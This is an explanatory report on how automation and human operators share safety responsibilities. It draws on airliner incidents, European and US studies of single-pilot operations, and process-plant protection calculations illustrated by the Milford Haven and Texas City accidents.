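The crew could have undone the mistake without knowing about it by following the airline's procedure for visual approaches. AIN's *Asiana 214* (2004) explains that the procedure called for switching both flight directors off together, which would have reset the autothrottle to control speed again. The crew did not do this, and with the engines idling, the speed kept falling. At about 200 feet the pilots realised that they were too low and too slow, but they did not start to go around until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late to climb away.

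The Asiana case tested the assumption that pilots know which parts of the job the automation is doing. According to GBH (2014), Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have kept controlling the speed after the pilot put it in HOLD. The NTSB found that the main cause was the crew's handling of the approach. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB also listed the complexity of the automation and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors.

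The two explanations are compatible. The pilots should have watched the speed, which was displayed throughout, but the system gave them little reason to suspect that it was no longer controlling the speed. The airline's automation policy may have made the misunderstanding more dangerous. *Operational Factors*, a set of NTSB staff slides, describes a policy of using as much automation as possible, with the autopilot usually left on down to 1,000 feet. According to the slides, the pilot flying was experienced but lacked critical flying skills.

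The accident-rate formula leaves out accidents like this one, because the autothrottle worked as designed and the crew had no failure to catch.

### Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230: too fast for a pilot to prevent

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet towards Perth when one of its three air data and inertial units began sending false values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down in response to false angle-of-attack data, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

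The computers' command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt to the ceiling, FlightGlobal reports. A weaker pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. Two units were working correctly, but the software meant to filter out false data let some through, and the envelope protection then acted to prevent a stall that did not exist.

No pilot could have prevented the first injuries, because the pitch-down command was over before a person could have understood it. The crew then regained level flight, declared an emergency and diverted to Learmonth, landing about an hour later, according to ATSB's *Aviation Occurrence Investigation AO-2008-070 Final, A333 In-flight upset*. They did this without knowing the cause or whether it would happen again. Fastened seat belts protected people from the pitch-down better than anything the pilots could have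 done.

Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that the dive was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. This is consistent with the limit of one in ten million for a hazardous failure. Airbus then redesigned the software that processes the angle of attack, which protects every later flight without requiring the crew to do anything.

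A similar upset happened on 30 October 2025, on JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark. The A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather, according to the NTSB text reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* reports that the aircraft pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew received minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

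In this case automation both caused the problem and ended it. The pilots then descended as a precaution and diverted to Tampa, where 15 people went to hospital, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025). JetBlue told the FAA that technical staff had used flight recorder data to trace the fault to one of the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), according to a report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. Unlike the Lion Air engineer, the technical staff did not have to rely on what the pilots remembered or chose to write down.

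Airbus warned four weeks later that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the flight controls. About 6,000 A320-family aircraft needed a change. Regulators ordered airlines to modify or replace the affected ELACs before further flights and barred them from reinstalling affected units. Most aircraft went back to an earlier software version. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that disruption in the United States was limited.

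### US Airways 1549 and Qantas 32: choosing what to do

On 15 January 2009, geese disabled both engines of a US Airways A320 at about 2,800 feet, soon after take-off from LaGuardia in New York. The crew landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

The crew's most important contribution was choosing where to land. The autopilot could follow a heading, but no automated system on board could compare LaGuardia, an airport in New Jersey and the river and pick the one that offered the best chance of survival. In the NTSB's simulator tests, pilots sometimes reached a runway when they turned back immediately. When investigators added a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the attempt ended in a crash.

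The captain also started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail, well before that step in the checklist. This kept the electricity on and preserved the flight envelope protection. The checklist was meant for engine failures at high altitude, and the crew had time for only about a third of it.

Unlike the pilots of Air France 447, the captain still had software that could prevent a stall while he concentrated on where to go. He could pull his control stick fully back without stalling because the software limited the angle of attack. In the last seconds it also limited how far he could raise the nose, which may have made the impact harder.

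The crew of Qantas 32 had much more time. On 4 November 2010, one of the Airbus A380's engines burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore, and fragments cut through wiring, fuel and hydraulic systems. The crew landed back at Singapore nearly two hours later, and none of the 469 people on board was injured.

The aircraft's monitoring system displayed dozens of fault messages, each with actions for the crew, and the pilots spent about 50 minutes working through them. The system helped them find damage they could not see, but it treated the faults largely one by one. Some messages called for moving fuel between tanks, and the crew decided against further transfers because they no longer trusted the damaged fuel system. An automated system that carried out every displayed action would have made those transfers.

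The pilots also tested how the aircraft handled before committing to land. Their computer could not calculate a landing distance at first, and after they corrected the inputs it predicted a margin of only about 100 metres. Five pilots were in the cockpit because the captain was undergoing a check, so some could work on the calculation while others flew. The flight is therefore a poor guide to what a normal crew of two or three would have managed.

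In both rescues, the automation kept the aircraft controllable and the crew decided which risks to take. The original failures were mechanical and hard to miss, so neither case shows that people are good at catching software that acts on false data.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on four factors that could affect whether a crew succeeds.

| Case | Time available | Clarity of the failure | Did automation work against the crew? | Had the crew practised it? |
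|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning | Poor | Yes, through misleading cues | Yes, but with different symptoms |
| 737 MAX accidents | Minutes in all, but seconds between pushes | Poor | Yes, repeatedly | Only a different kind of stabiliser runaway |
| Asiana 214 | About half a minute below 500 feet | Poor, since nothing had broken | No, but it left the speed uncontrolled | Little manual flying |
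| Qantas 72 | Under two seconds for the first command | Poor | Yes, briefly | No |
| JetBlue 1230 | Four or five seconds | Poor | Yes, until the autopilot corrected it | Probably not |
| US Airways 1549 | About three and a half minutes | Good | Mostly no | Not at low altitude |
| Qantas 32 | Nearly two hours | Good for the engine, poor for other damage | No, but it produced many messages | Only parts of it |

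The time available to the crew only partly explains the results. Lion Air 610's crew struggled with MCAS for longer than US Airways 1549 was in the air without engines. Time is decisive only when crews have very little or a lot of it. Qantas 72's pilots had far too little time to stop the first pitch-down, while Qantas 32's had enough to test the aircraft and check their calculations.

Whether a crew had practised the exact failure is also a weak predictor of the outcome. Air France 447's co-pilots had recently done an exercise on unreliable airspeed and still lost control, while the US Airways crew ditched safely without ever having practised losing both engines at such a low altitude. General flying skill may matter more than rehearsing a particular failure, but the table cannot show that.

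How clear the failure was and how the automation behaved match the outcomes better. In the Hudson landing, the loss of both engines was obvious and the software mostly helped. On Air France 447 and the MAX flights, the pilots had to work out what was wrong while the automation gave misleading cues or moved the controls. Designers can influence both factors directly by making software compare sensor readings and show pilots which data it has rejected.

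Comparing crews that met nearly the same fault provides more convincing evidence. Two Lion Air crews flew the same aircraft with the same bad sensor on consecutive days. One landed and the other crashed. The crew that landed had a third pilot in the cockpit, who noticed the dive. But Asiana 214 also had a third pilot, and all three missed the change of mode, so an extra pilot helps only by noticing something the others miss.

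People remember these flights because of a disaster, a dramatic rescue or a repair to thousands of aircraft, so they can't show how often crews succeed. It is also easy to call a failure "clear" after learning that the crew understood it. With seven cases and four factors, a writer could find support for almost any theory. The 13 earlier airspeed failures and the 27 stick-shaker activations are better evidence of how crews usually cope because they include flights that would otherwise have been forgotten, though these records still leave out events that crews never reported.

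## Can an airliner be flown safely with one pilot?

Aircraft manufacturers have asked European regulators to consider letting airliners fly with one pilot at the controls. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Under single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot would fly alone from take-off to landing. According to EASA, European rules currently require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. Nobody has yet shown that either type of operation would be as safe as flying with two pilots.

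### The case for flying alone in the cruise

On very long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others sleep. If one pilot could fly alone while the other slept, a flight that now needs three pilots would need only two. Cruise is the obvious phase to start with because the autopilot does nearly all the flying then. Some aircraft can also descend automatically if the cabin loses pressure, or steer away from another aircraft. These systems use conventional software.

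Pilots already fly alone for short periods, when a colleague goes to the toilet or takes a "controlled rest", a nap of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit seat. Supporters of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) can present them as a longer version of the same thing, with better sleep for the resting pilot.

The savings are less certain than they look. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examined each of an airline's costs and found that eMCO would leave most of them unchanged and add some for training and new equipment. Rutten, Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to. Yet they define eMCO as a way to extend flight time with the minimum crew, which seems to require the same rule change that their cost analysis left out.

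Better rest would be valuable in itself. In *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, Walsh (2026) reports that nearly 77% of pilots in a European Cockpit Association survey said they had experienced microsleeps in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. The association represents pilots, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, but even when two pilots are in their seats, one or both may not be alert. Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested overall.

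### How the European study worked

EASA commissioned the study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), which worked with its German counterpart, DLR. The researchers described how a normal crew handles about two dozen situations, from a radio call to an engine failure. They then asked what would change in each if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. In the experiments, they used an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and waking up, and an A350 simulator to study normal flying and failures.

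In the experiments, a solo segment lasted 150 minutes and went roughly like this:

1. The crew checked that the autopilot was on, that no important system had failed and that they expected no disruption, such as bad weather.
2. They discussed the route ahead and what to do if something went wrong.
3. One pilot left the cockpit to rest. The other flew alone, and could end the segment early if a problem needed two people.
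4. After waking, the resting pilot had to wait 15 minutes before taking any action or joining in decisions.
5. The pilots briefed each other and went back to sharing the work.

The table compares the length of a solo segment with other times that matter during it. All the figures except the Air France one come from the study.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Useful consciousness after sudden pressure loss at 35,000 feet | 15–30 seconds |
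| A fellow pilot notices subtle incapacitation | 90 seconds on average |
| Air France 447, from autopilot disconnection to impact | 4 minutes 23 seconds |
| Waiting period after waking, in the experiments | 15 minutes |
| Grogginess after waking, in earlier research | Up to 35 minutes |
| Average gap between a healthy pilot's toilet breaks | Just over 2 hours |
| Solo segment | 2 hours 30 minutes |

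### If the pilot at the controls is ill or drowsy

If a pilot collapses while the aircraft is cruising, the autopilot keeps flying, so the aircraft is not in immediate danger. It becomes dangerous if something else goes wrong before anyone notices, or if the pilot is awake but confused and gives the computers bad instructions.

Confusion and drowsiness seem to be far more common than collapse. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites research that puts medical incapacitation at less than one case per million flight hours. In the NLR survey, pilots noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which is at least 2,000 times the medical rate. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. But tiredness is a serious problem for a pilot flying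 alone. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

In a two-pilot cockpit, the other pilot can see closed eyes, sweating or an illogical action, and can ask what is wrong. The researchers found no device that detects the same range of problems. Eye-tracking cameras may not work well with sunglasses or in changing light. Software that looks for strange control inputs has few inputs to check during cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods. Cabin crew could visit every 15 minutes, but a problem would then go unnoticed for seven or eight minutes on average, five times as long as with a second pilot. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

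Older accident records show how much a second pilot can matter. Between 1980 and 1989, American charter flights and other on-demand services had 32 recorded cases of pilot incapacitation. These led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Part of the difference may be that airlines recorded harmless cases more thoroughly, but their record would still be hard for any replacement to match. The other pilot was also probably awake or close at hand in each case.

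### Waking the other pilot

Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, limits how much the resting pilot can help. People judge their own recovery poorly and may feel ready too soon. The 15-minute wait was meant to give the pilot time to recover, but most pilots in the A350 experiment found it hard to keep to. They thought it especially unrealistic to expect a captain to wait a fixed time before helping in an emergency.

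A pilot who has just woken may make a mistake out of grogginess if they help at once, but waiting leaves their colleague to handle the worst part of the emergency alone. On Air France 447, the whole emergency lasted less than a third of the waiting period.

The experiments also produced some reassuring results. In the A320 simulator, crews who had just ended a solo segment handled an engine fire as well as other crews, and pilots generally rated the workload of flying alone as comfortable. However, few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the test left out the hardest few minutes, before the second pilot could help. Crews also reported that it was hard to work as a team again, partly because one pilot had missed so much of the flight.

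Sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask. A pilot who does not will probably be unconscious until the aircraft descends to a lower altitude.

### Losing the cross-check

The hardest problem to solve may be the loss of cross-checking between pilots. In the A350 experiment, a pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency in the cabin chose an unsuitable diversion airport. The mistake lasted until the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software can make some predictable checks, such as whether an entry is physically possible, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace the full range of checks pilots make on each other.

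Even a toilet break creates a gap in cover. The study concluded that the pilot flying would have to stay strapped in for the whole solo segment, which is longer than the average interval between toilet breaks. If that pilot cannot wait, the only pilot left to fly the aircraft has just woken up.

### What EASA concluded

EASA accepted the researchers' finding that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying eMCO is dangerous. Nobody in the project estimated how many more accidents eMCO would cause, and the simulator experiments were too small to provide an estimate.

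EASA also notes that the study used today's cockpit as its reference. Manufacturers told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and support briefings, but gave no details of how these would work. The study could therefore identify what a second pilot does that current equipment cannot, but it did not test the equipment meant to replace that pilot. Manufacturers could answer much of this criticism by letting independent researchers test their designs.

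A more basic obstacle to SiPO is that if the only pilot collapses during take-off or landing, something else must take control almost at once. Rutten and colleagues considered using a flight attendant or off-duty pilot as a backup, but that person would need regular training and would have to be on every flight. They also considered help from the ground, which would depend on a secure and reliable radio link. They concluded that a SiPO aircraft would have to be able to fly and land by itself.

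Flying an airliner with one pilot would require very reliable automation, because it would have to take over if the pilot were incapacitated. If that happened suddenly once in a million flight hours, the automation could fail to save the aircraft in no more than one in 1,000 cases. This would keep the resulting crashes to one in a billion flight hours, the usual limit for a catastrophic system failure. With automation this capable, the pilot would mostly monitor the aircraft and stay ready to make an unpredictable decision, which is work that people do poorly.

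### Manufacturers, regulators and unions

EASA now wants to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew's alertness and detects incapacitation. Airlines would first use it with two pilots on board, and EASA would consider smaller crews only if the resulting data showed a safety benefit. Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* describes the decision as a pause, and EASA has kept open the long-term possibility of single-pilot flight. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reports that the agency is also moving towards specific requirements for AI.

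This order makes sense because the technology can help before anyone decides whether to remove a pilot. An alarm that wakes a dozing pilot is useful in any cockpit, and airlines can count its false alarms and missed cases while a second pilot is there to deal with them.

Airbus said in a 2022 presentation that its aims for eMCO included managing drowsiness and incapacitation, simplifying the cockpit, helping with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break. The list closely matches the hazards NLR examined, so the disagreement is mainly about whether these problems have been solved.

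Unions oppose the whole idea, and in December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign by the pilots' groups ALPA and IFALPA to keep two pilots at the controls throughout every passenger flight. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Sara Nelson, who chairs its aviation section, says "one pilot means no backup". That overstates the case against eMCO, which keeps a second pilot on board, though a sleeping pilot is clearly a worse backup than one who is awake.

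Both sides have money at stake. Aircraft that needed fewer pilots would give manufacturers a selling point and could save airlines money on wages, but pilots would lose jobs. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* openly presents the campaign as a defence of staffing across aviation, including cabin crew and air traffic controllers. The campaign also argues that first officers learn to be captains by flying beside one. This argument concerns safety as well as jobs, because smaller crews could leave the next generation of captains with less experience. It would apply much more strongly to SiPO than to eMCO, in which two pilots would still share the take-off and landing.

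### What happened with one-pilot Citations

Small business jets provide some evidence from real flights. For more than forty years, the FAA let trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citation jets alone, although the jets' certification required two pilots. It ended the practice in September 2026, a change that affected roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

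The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives two main reasons. The first is that the training system had broken down. Of 14 exemption holders in one category of training provider, 13 lost their exemptions or could not renew them because they had violated the conditions or ignored requests for information. The FAA found missing records, training in the wrong kind of simulator and falsified paperwork for examiners' checks.

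The other reason is the accident record. Over 18 years, these Citations, when flown by one pilot, had accidents about twice as often as smaller Citation models that the FAA had approved for one pilot. Both groups had a single pilot, so the comparison cannot show what a second pilot adds. The FAA counted accidents per aircraft instead of per flight hour, so if each larger jet flew twice as many hours, the two groups would have had about the same accident rate per hour.

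FAA administrator Bryan Bedford later described the evidence differently, saying that the accident record of Citations flown under the exemption was more than twice that of two-pilot operations, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). That would be the right comparison, but the FAA's notice does not contain it. Citation owners, who save money by flying without a second pilot, have asked for the underlying data.

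The notice also cites two fatal crashes. In May 2025, a Citation crashed near San Diego, killing six people on board. The FAA found that the pilot had received an improper check six months earlier. In December 2025, another Citation crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, killing seven. Ryan (2026) reports in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* that the second pilot on board was not qualified to act as co-pilot. Investigators had not determined the cause of either crash when the FAA published its decision, so neither yet shows that a qualified co-pilot would have saved the aircraft.

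None of this applies directly to airliners, which have newer equipment and professional crews. Airlines also remain responsible for their pilots, whereas the Citation training providers had no further role once a pilot qualified. The compliance failures are still relevant to eMCO, because its safety would depend on rules about briefings, rest and waking up that airlines would have to enforce for decades.

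The FAA granted the first exemption in 1984 partly because no data specifically showed that flying with one pilot was less safe. EASA has instead required evidence that safety would be equal. For an airliner with hundreds of passengers, EASA's approach is much easier to defend.

### When the aircraft lands itself

In emergency automatic landing, the automation backs up the pilot, which reverses the usual arrangement. Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020, can start when someone presses a button, when the pilot stops responding or when the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, flies there and announces its plans by radio. It then lowers the flaps and wheels, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Autoland is also conventional software. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

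Garmin's Emergency Autoland system had its first complete use in an emergency on 20 December 2025, on a King Air turboprop flying from Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The two pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system took over automatically. They could have switched it off, but they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed, so they let it land near Denver while they watched, ready to take back control.

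Autoland worked, but both pilots were conscious, so the flight did not test the situation for which people most want the system, an incapacitated pilot. The system still broadcast "pilot incapacitation", and the control tower treated the aircraft as unable to communicate by radio. According to the operator, the pilots could not keep some of the system's functions and do the rest themselves. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails half the time has an even chance of succeeding on its first use.

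To use this kind of automatic landing system in large airliners, engineers would first have to decide when the computer may overrule a pilot. The system could take control from a healthy pilot at a dangerous moment if it acted too early, but would be useless close to the ground if it waited too long. It would also need protection against false satellite-navigation signals and enough redundancy to land after other equipment had failed. Choosing where to land is harder for a damaged airliner, because the best option may not be a runway, as when US Airways 1549 landed on the Hudson River after both engines failed.

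The system would also have to be much more reliable on an airliner. When the only pilot of a small aircraft collapses, the passengers may have no other hope, so even a system that worked nine times in ten would save most of them. On an airliner, that system would be a poor replacement for a co-pilot. If airlines kept both pilots and added the system, it would be needed only when both were disabled, which is so rare that airlines might wait decades for useful data. They could learn much sooner whether drowsiness monitors work, because real cases of drowsiness would occur every week.

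## How much does a human response count for in factories and process plants?

Engineers who certify airliners usually treat a pilot's planned response to a failure as certain. Engineers in refineries and chemical plants instead assume some chance, normally one in ten, that the operator will fail to deal with an alarm, and use it to calculate how reliable the automatic shutdown must be. Robot standards are stricter and do not let designers rely on somebody pressing an emergency stop.

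A failure rate of one in ten is a sensible estimate for an operator responding to a clear alarm with enough time for a practised response. That estimate is far too optimistic when the alarm depends on the instrument that has failed, or when it arrives with hundreds of others.

### The layers in a process plant

Suppose a heated vessel could burst if its pressure rose too far. A typical plant would have four layers of protection against this:

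1. The control system measures the pressure and adjusts the heating to keep it steady.
2. If the pressure passes a set limit, an alarm sounds and an operator has to correct the problem.
3. At a higher limit, an automatic shutdown cuts off the heat without waiting for anyone. It should have its own sensor, logic and valve.
4. If the pressure still rises, it forces open a relief valve. Only a spring holds the valve shut, so it needs no electricity or signal.

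A few plants let machine-learning software adjust the controls, but the shutdowns and relief valves are conventional.

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic shutdowns in the process industries, classifies these shutdowns by safety integrity level (SIL). Each level covers a range of probabilities of failure on demand (PFD).

| Level | PFD | Fails at most |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | Once in 10 demands |
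| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | Once in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | Once in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | Once in 10,000 |

These figures depend heavily on testing, because a shutdown valve can seize without anyone noticing until an emergency. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives the usual approximation for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which multiplies the rate of undetected dangerous failures by half the time between tests. A valve that seizes once in 50 years on average has a PFD of 0.01 if technicians test it every year, and 0.05 if they test it every five years. So the automatic layer also relies on people, though their work happens months before the emergency. At Buncefield, the independent high-level switch did not work because nobody had fitted its padlock.

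### Calculating what the shutdown must do

Many companies choose the SIL by layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which Dow and other chemical companies developed in the 1990s. IEC (2016) describes LOPA in an informative annex, so companies may use other methods. An engineer estimates how often something goes wrong, multiplies that by the PFD of each barrier, and compares the result with a target. If the result is above the target, the automatic shutdown has to reduce it to the target.

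In this example, a vessel's control system fails dangerously once in ten years, and the company's target is no more than one burst in 100,000 years. In the second column, the operator gets the usual credit for responding to the alarm. In the third, the operator gets none because the alarm uses the same sensor as the control system, and that sensor has failed.

| | Independent alarm | Alarm shares the failed sensor |
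|---|---|---|
| Control failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Operator's PFD | 0.1 | 1 |
| Relief valve's PFD | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bursts per year without a shutdown | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Target per year | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| PFD the shutdown needs | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With an independent alarm, the weakest shutdown system in the SIL 1 range would be barely sufficient. Without one, the shutdown must be ten times more reliable, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If the company wrongly counted the operator's response as a safeguard and installed a shutdown with a PFD of 0.1, the vessel would burst once in 10,000 years instead of once in 100,000, and nobody could detect the difference from the plant's daily operation.

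Real alarms often fall between these cases because the shared sensor causes only some control failures. If it causes 30% of them and the operator handles 90% of the rest, the operator's overall PFD is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.37.

Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, applies the method to a petrol tank like the one at Buncefield, with five possible causes of an overflow. The operator's response to the alarm gets a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 for three of the causes, but no credit for the other two, a stuck tank gauge and a failed inlet valve. No single cause requires more than safety integrity level (SIL) 1, but added together they require a shutdown with a PFD of about 0.0046, which is SIL 2.

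Three of the causes are human mistakes, such as opening the valves to the wrong tank, and together they make up 82% of the calculated risk. The inputs are illustrative, but the result shows why counting operators only as protection is misleading.

### What an alarm needs before it counts

After Buncefield, British regulators and industry set up the Process Safety Leadership Group, which published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* in 2009. Its guidance divides an alarm function into a sensor, a light or sound that attracts attention, an operator, and the equipment the operator uses to make things safe. The alarm function earns credit in a simple layer of protection analysis (LOPA) only if all four parts are separate from whatever failed and from every other layer. For example, it earns no credit if the operator has to close the same valve that stuck open.

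The operator also has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before it is too late to bring the process back under control. The guidance gives the example of a tank 20 metres high that fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The automatic shutdown takes two minutes to stop the flow, during which the level rises 8 cm, so the designers set it to trigger 8 cm below the top. They allow the operator five minutes, so they set the alarm another 20 cm lower.

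Five minutes may be enough to close a valve from the control room, but it leaves much less margin if the operator has to radio a colleague to walk across the site and turn a wheel. Designers could allow ten minutes by setting the alarm another 20 cm lower, which would give up 100 cubic metres of storage. The guidance warns them against assuming that the response is obvious, because on a well-run site even an experienced operator may never have heard that alarm.

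A second person can add protection only if there is reason to expect them to notice what the first person missed. The first may also take less care, knowing that somebody will check. In Chambers's tank example, the second operator earns credit because they measure the level independently of the control room and can trigger the shutdown, whereas someone who only looked at the same screen would earn none.

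### Where one in ten comes from

The figure of 0.1 began as a limit on what companies could claim, and it applies to ordinary control systems with no human in them as well as to alarms with an operator. To claim a better figure for an alarm, a company must build and assess the whole function to SIL 1, including each of the operator's four steps. The Process Safety Leadership Group follows EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, in ruling out SIL 2 for any function that includes an operator's response.

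*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that fuel storage companies had sent to the British regulator. The companies usually treated the standard's limit of 0.1 as if it were a measurement, with no evidence from their own site. Many also failed to show that the layers of protection were independent. One listed failure of its tank gauge as a cause of overfilling, then counted alarms that relied on the same gauge as protection.

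That company had given its operators a more cautious PFD of 0.3. Chambers and colleagues thought this reasonable if the operator had nothing else to do, which suggests that 0.1 is optimistic for a busy operator. The company also cut its risk estimate by four-fifths to account for staff training, although training is already part of how well the operator responds. Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its answer would change if an assumption was wrong.

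Human-reliability methods give a rough check on the figure. In HEART, which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s, an assessor starts with a baseline error rate for the type of task and multiplies it for conditions that make mistakes more likely. A routine, well-practised task has an error rate of 0.02. A severe shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11, and an unfamiliar situation by up to 17. If the assessor judges each condition to be at a fifth of its full strength, the multipliers are 3 and 4.2, and the error rate becomes 0.25.

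THERP, a method from the American nuclear industry, puts more weight on time. It assumes that a control-room team will almost certainly not have diagnosed an unexpected fault after one minute. The chance of failure falls to 0.1 after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20 and 0.001 after 30. By these figures, the five minutes allowed in the tank example would be too short to justify 0.1 if the operator had to work out what was wrong. A figure of 0.1 is more believable if the alarm has one meaning and one practised response, because the operator then has almost nothing to diagnose.

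Both methods rest largely on expert judgement, so they cannot prove 0.1 right or wrong. But under both methods the figure should vary widely with the situation, while companies tend to use the same one everywhere.

### Milford Haven: too many alarms

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. An electrical storm had disrupted the plant about five hours earlier. Liquid had been flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overwhelmed the equipment that collects waste from the relief valves, and a pipe broke.

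In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators received 275 alarms, more than one every three seconds. They could hardly have read them all, let alone diagnosed each one and planned a response. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the number of alarms among the causes, along with displays that gave no overview of the process and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

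THERP estimates that an operator's chance of failing to act on a particular alarm is one in 10,000 if it sounds alone, but one in four if it is among more than 40 sounding close together. LOPA normally assesses one alarm at a time, as if no others were sounding. In the worked example, a PFD of 0.25 for the operator would mean the shutdown needed a PFD of 0.04 instead of 0.1.

An upset can also start several accidents at once, and the same operator must respond to all of them. Ten separate LOPA studies might each assign that operator a PFD of 0.1, but a single storm could trigger all ten alarms. Chambers (2016) says HSE refuses to credit an operator who has other demands on their time. The rule is sound, but taken literally it would exclude most operators during a serious upset.

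### Texas City: instruments that agreed on the wrong answer

On 23 March 2005, false information misled operators who were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance at BP's Texas City refinery. They pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

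The level gauge covered only a short section near the bottom of the tower. The liquid soon rose above this section, and as it warmed and became less dense, the reading went down.

| Time | Displayed level (share of the gauge's range) | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 20 metres |
| 11:50 | 88% | 30 metres |
| 12:42 | 80% | 43 metres |
| 13:04 | 78%, or 2.4 metres | 48 metres |

The operator at the controls expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, so the false reading looked normal. A separate high-level alarm had failed, and its silence reassured him. The gauge's own alarm had been on since 3:09 that morning, but crews routinely filled the tower past the alarm level during start-ups. Nobody could check the level by eye because the sight glass had been too dirty to read for years.

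The flow readings still provided one good clue, with 20,000 barrels a day going in and only about 4,100 coming out. Even the outflow reading was too high, because almost nothing was leaving. The operator also knew that he had closed the outlet valve. However, the two flows were on different screens, and the control system did not calculate the difference.

He had little time to work this out. BP had estimated that running his three units normally took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, and he was also handling a start-up. The unit's experienced supervisor had left for a family emergency. The CSB found that operators were probably tired after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

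When the pressure rose, the crew reduced the heating and, shortly before 13:00, finally got liquid flowing out of the bottom of the tower. But this hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the contents of the tower heated up and expanded faster, which helped push liquid over the top. Starting the outflow earlier in the morning would have prevented the accident.

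The relief valves then opened as designed and released nearly 200,000 litres in six minutes. They led to a 1950s-style drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the top of the stack and formed the cloud that exploded. In a LOPA for a burst tower, those valves would count as a success. An engineer would have to analyse the release itself to see that they only moved the danger from the tower to the stack.

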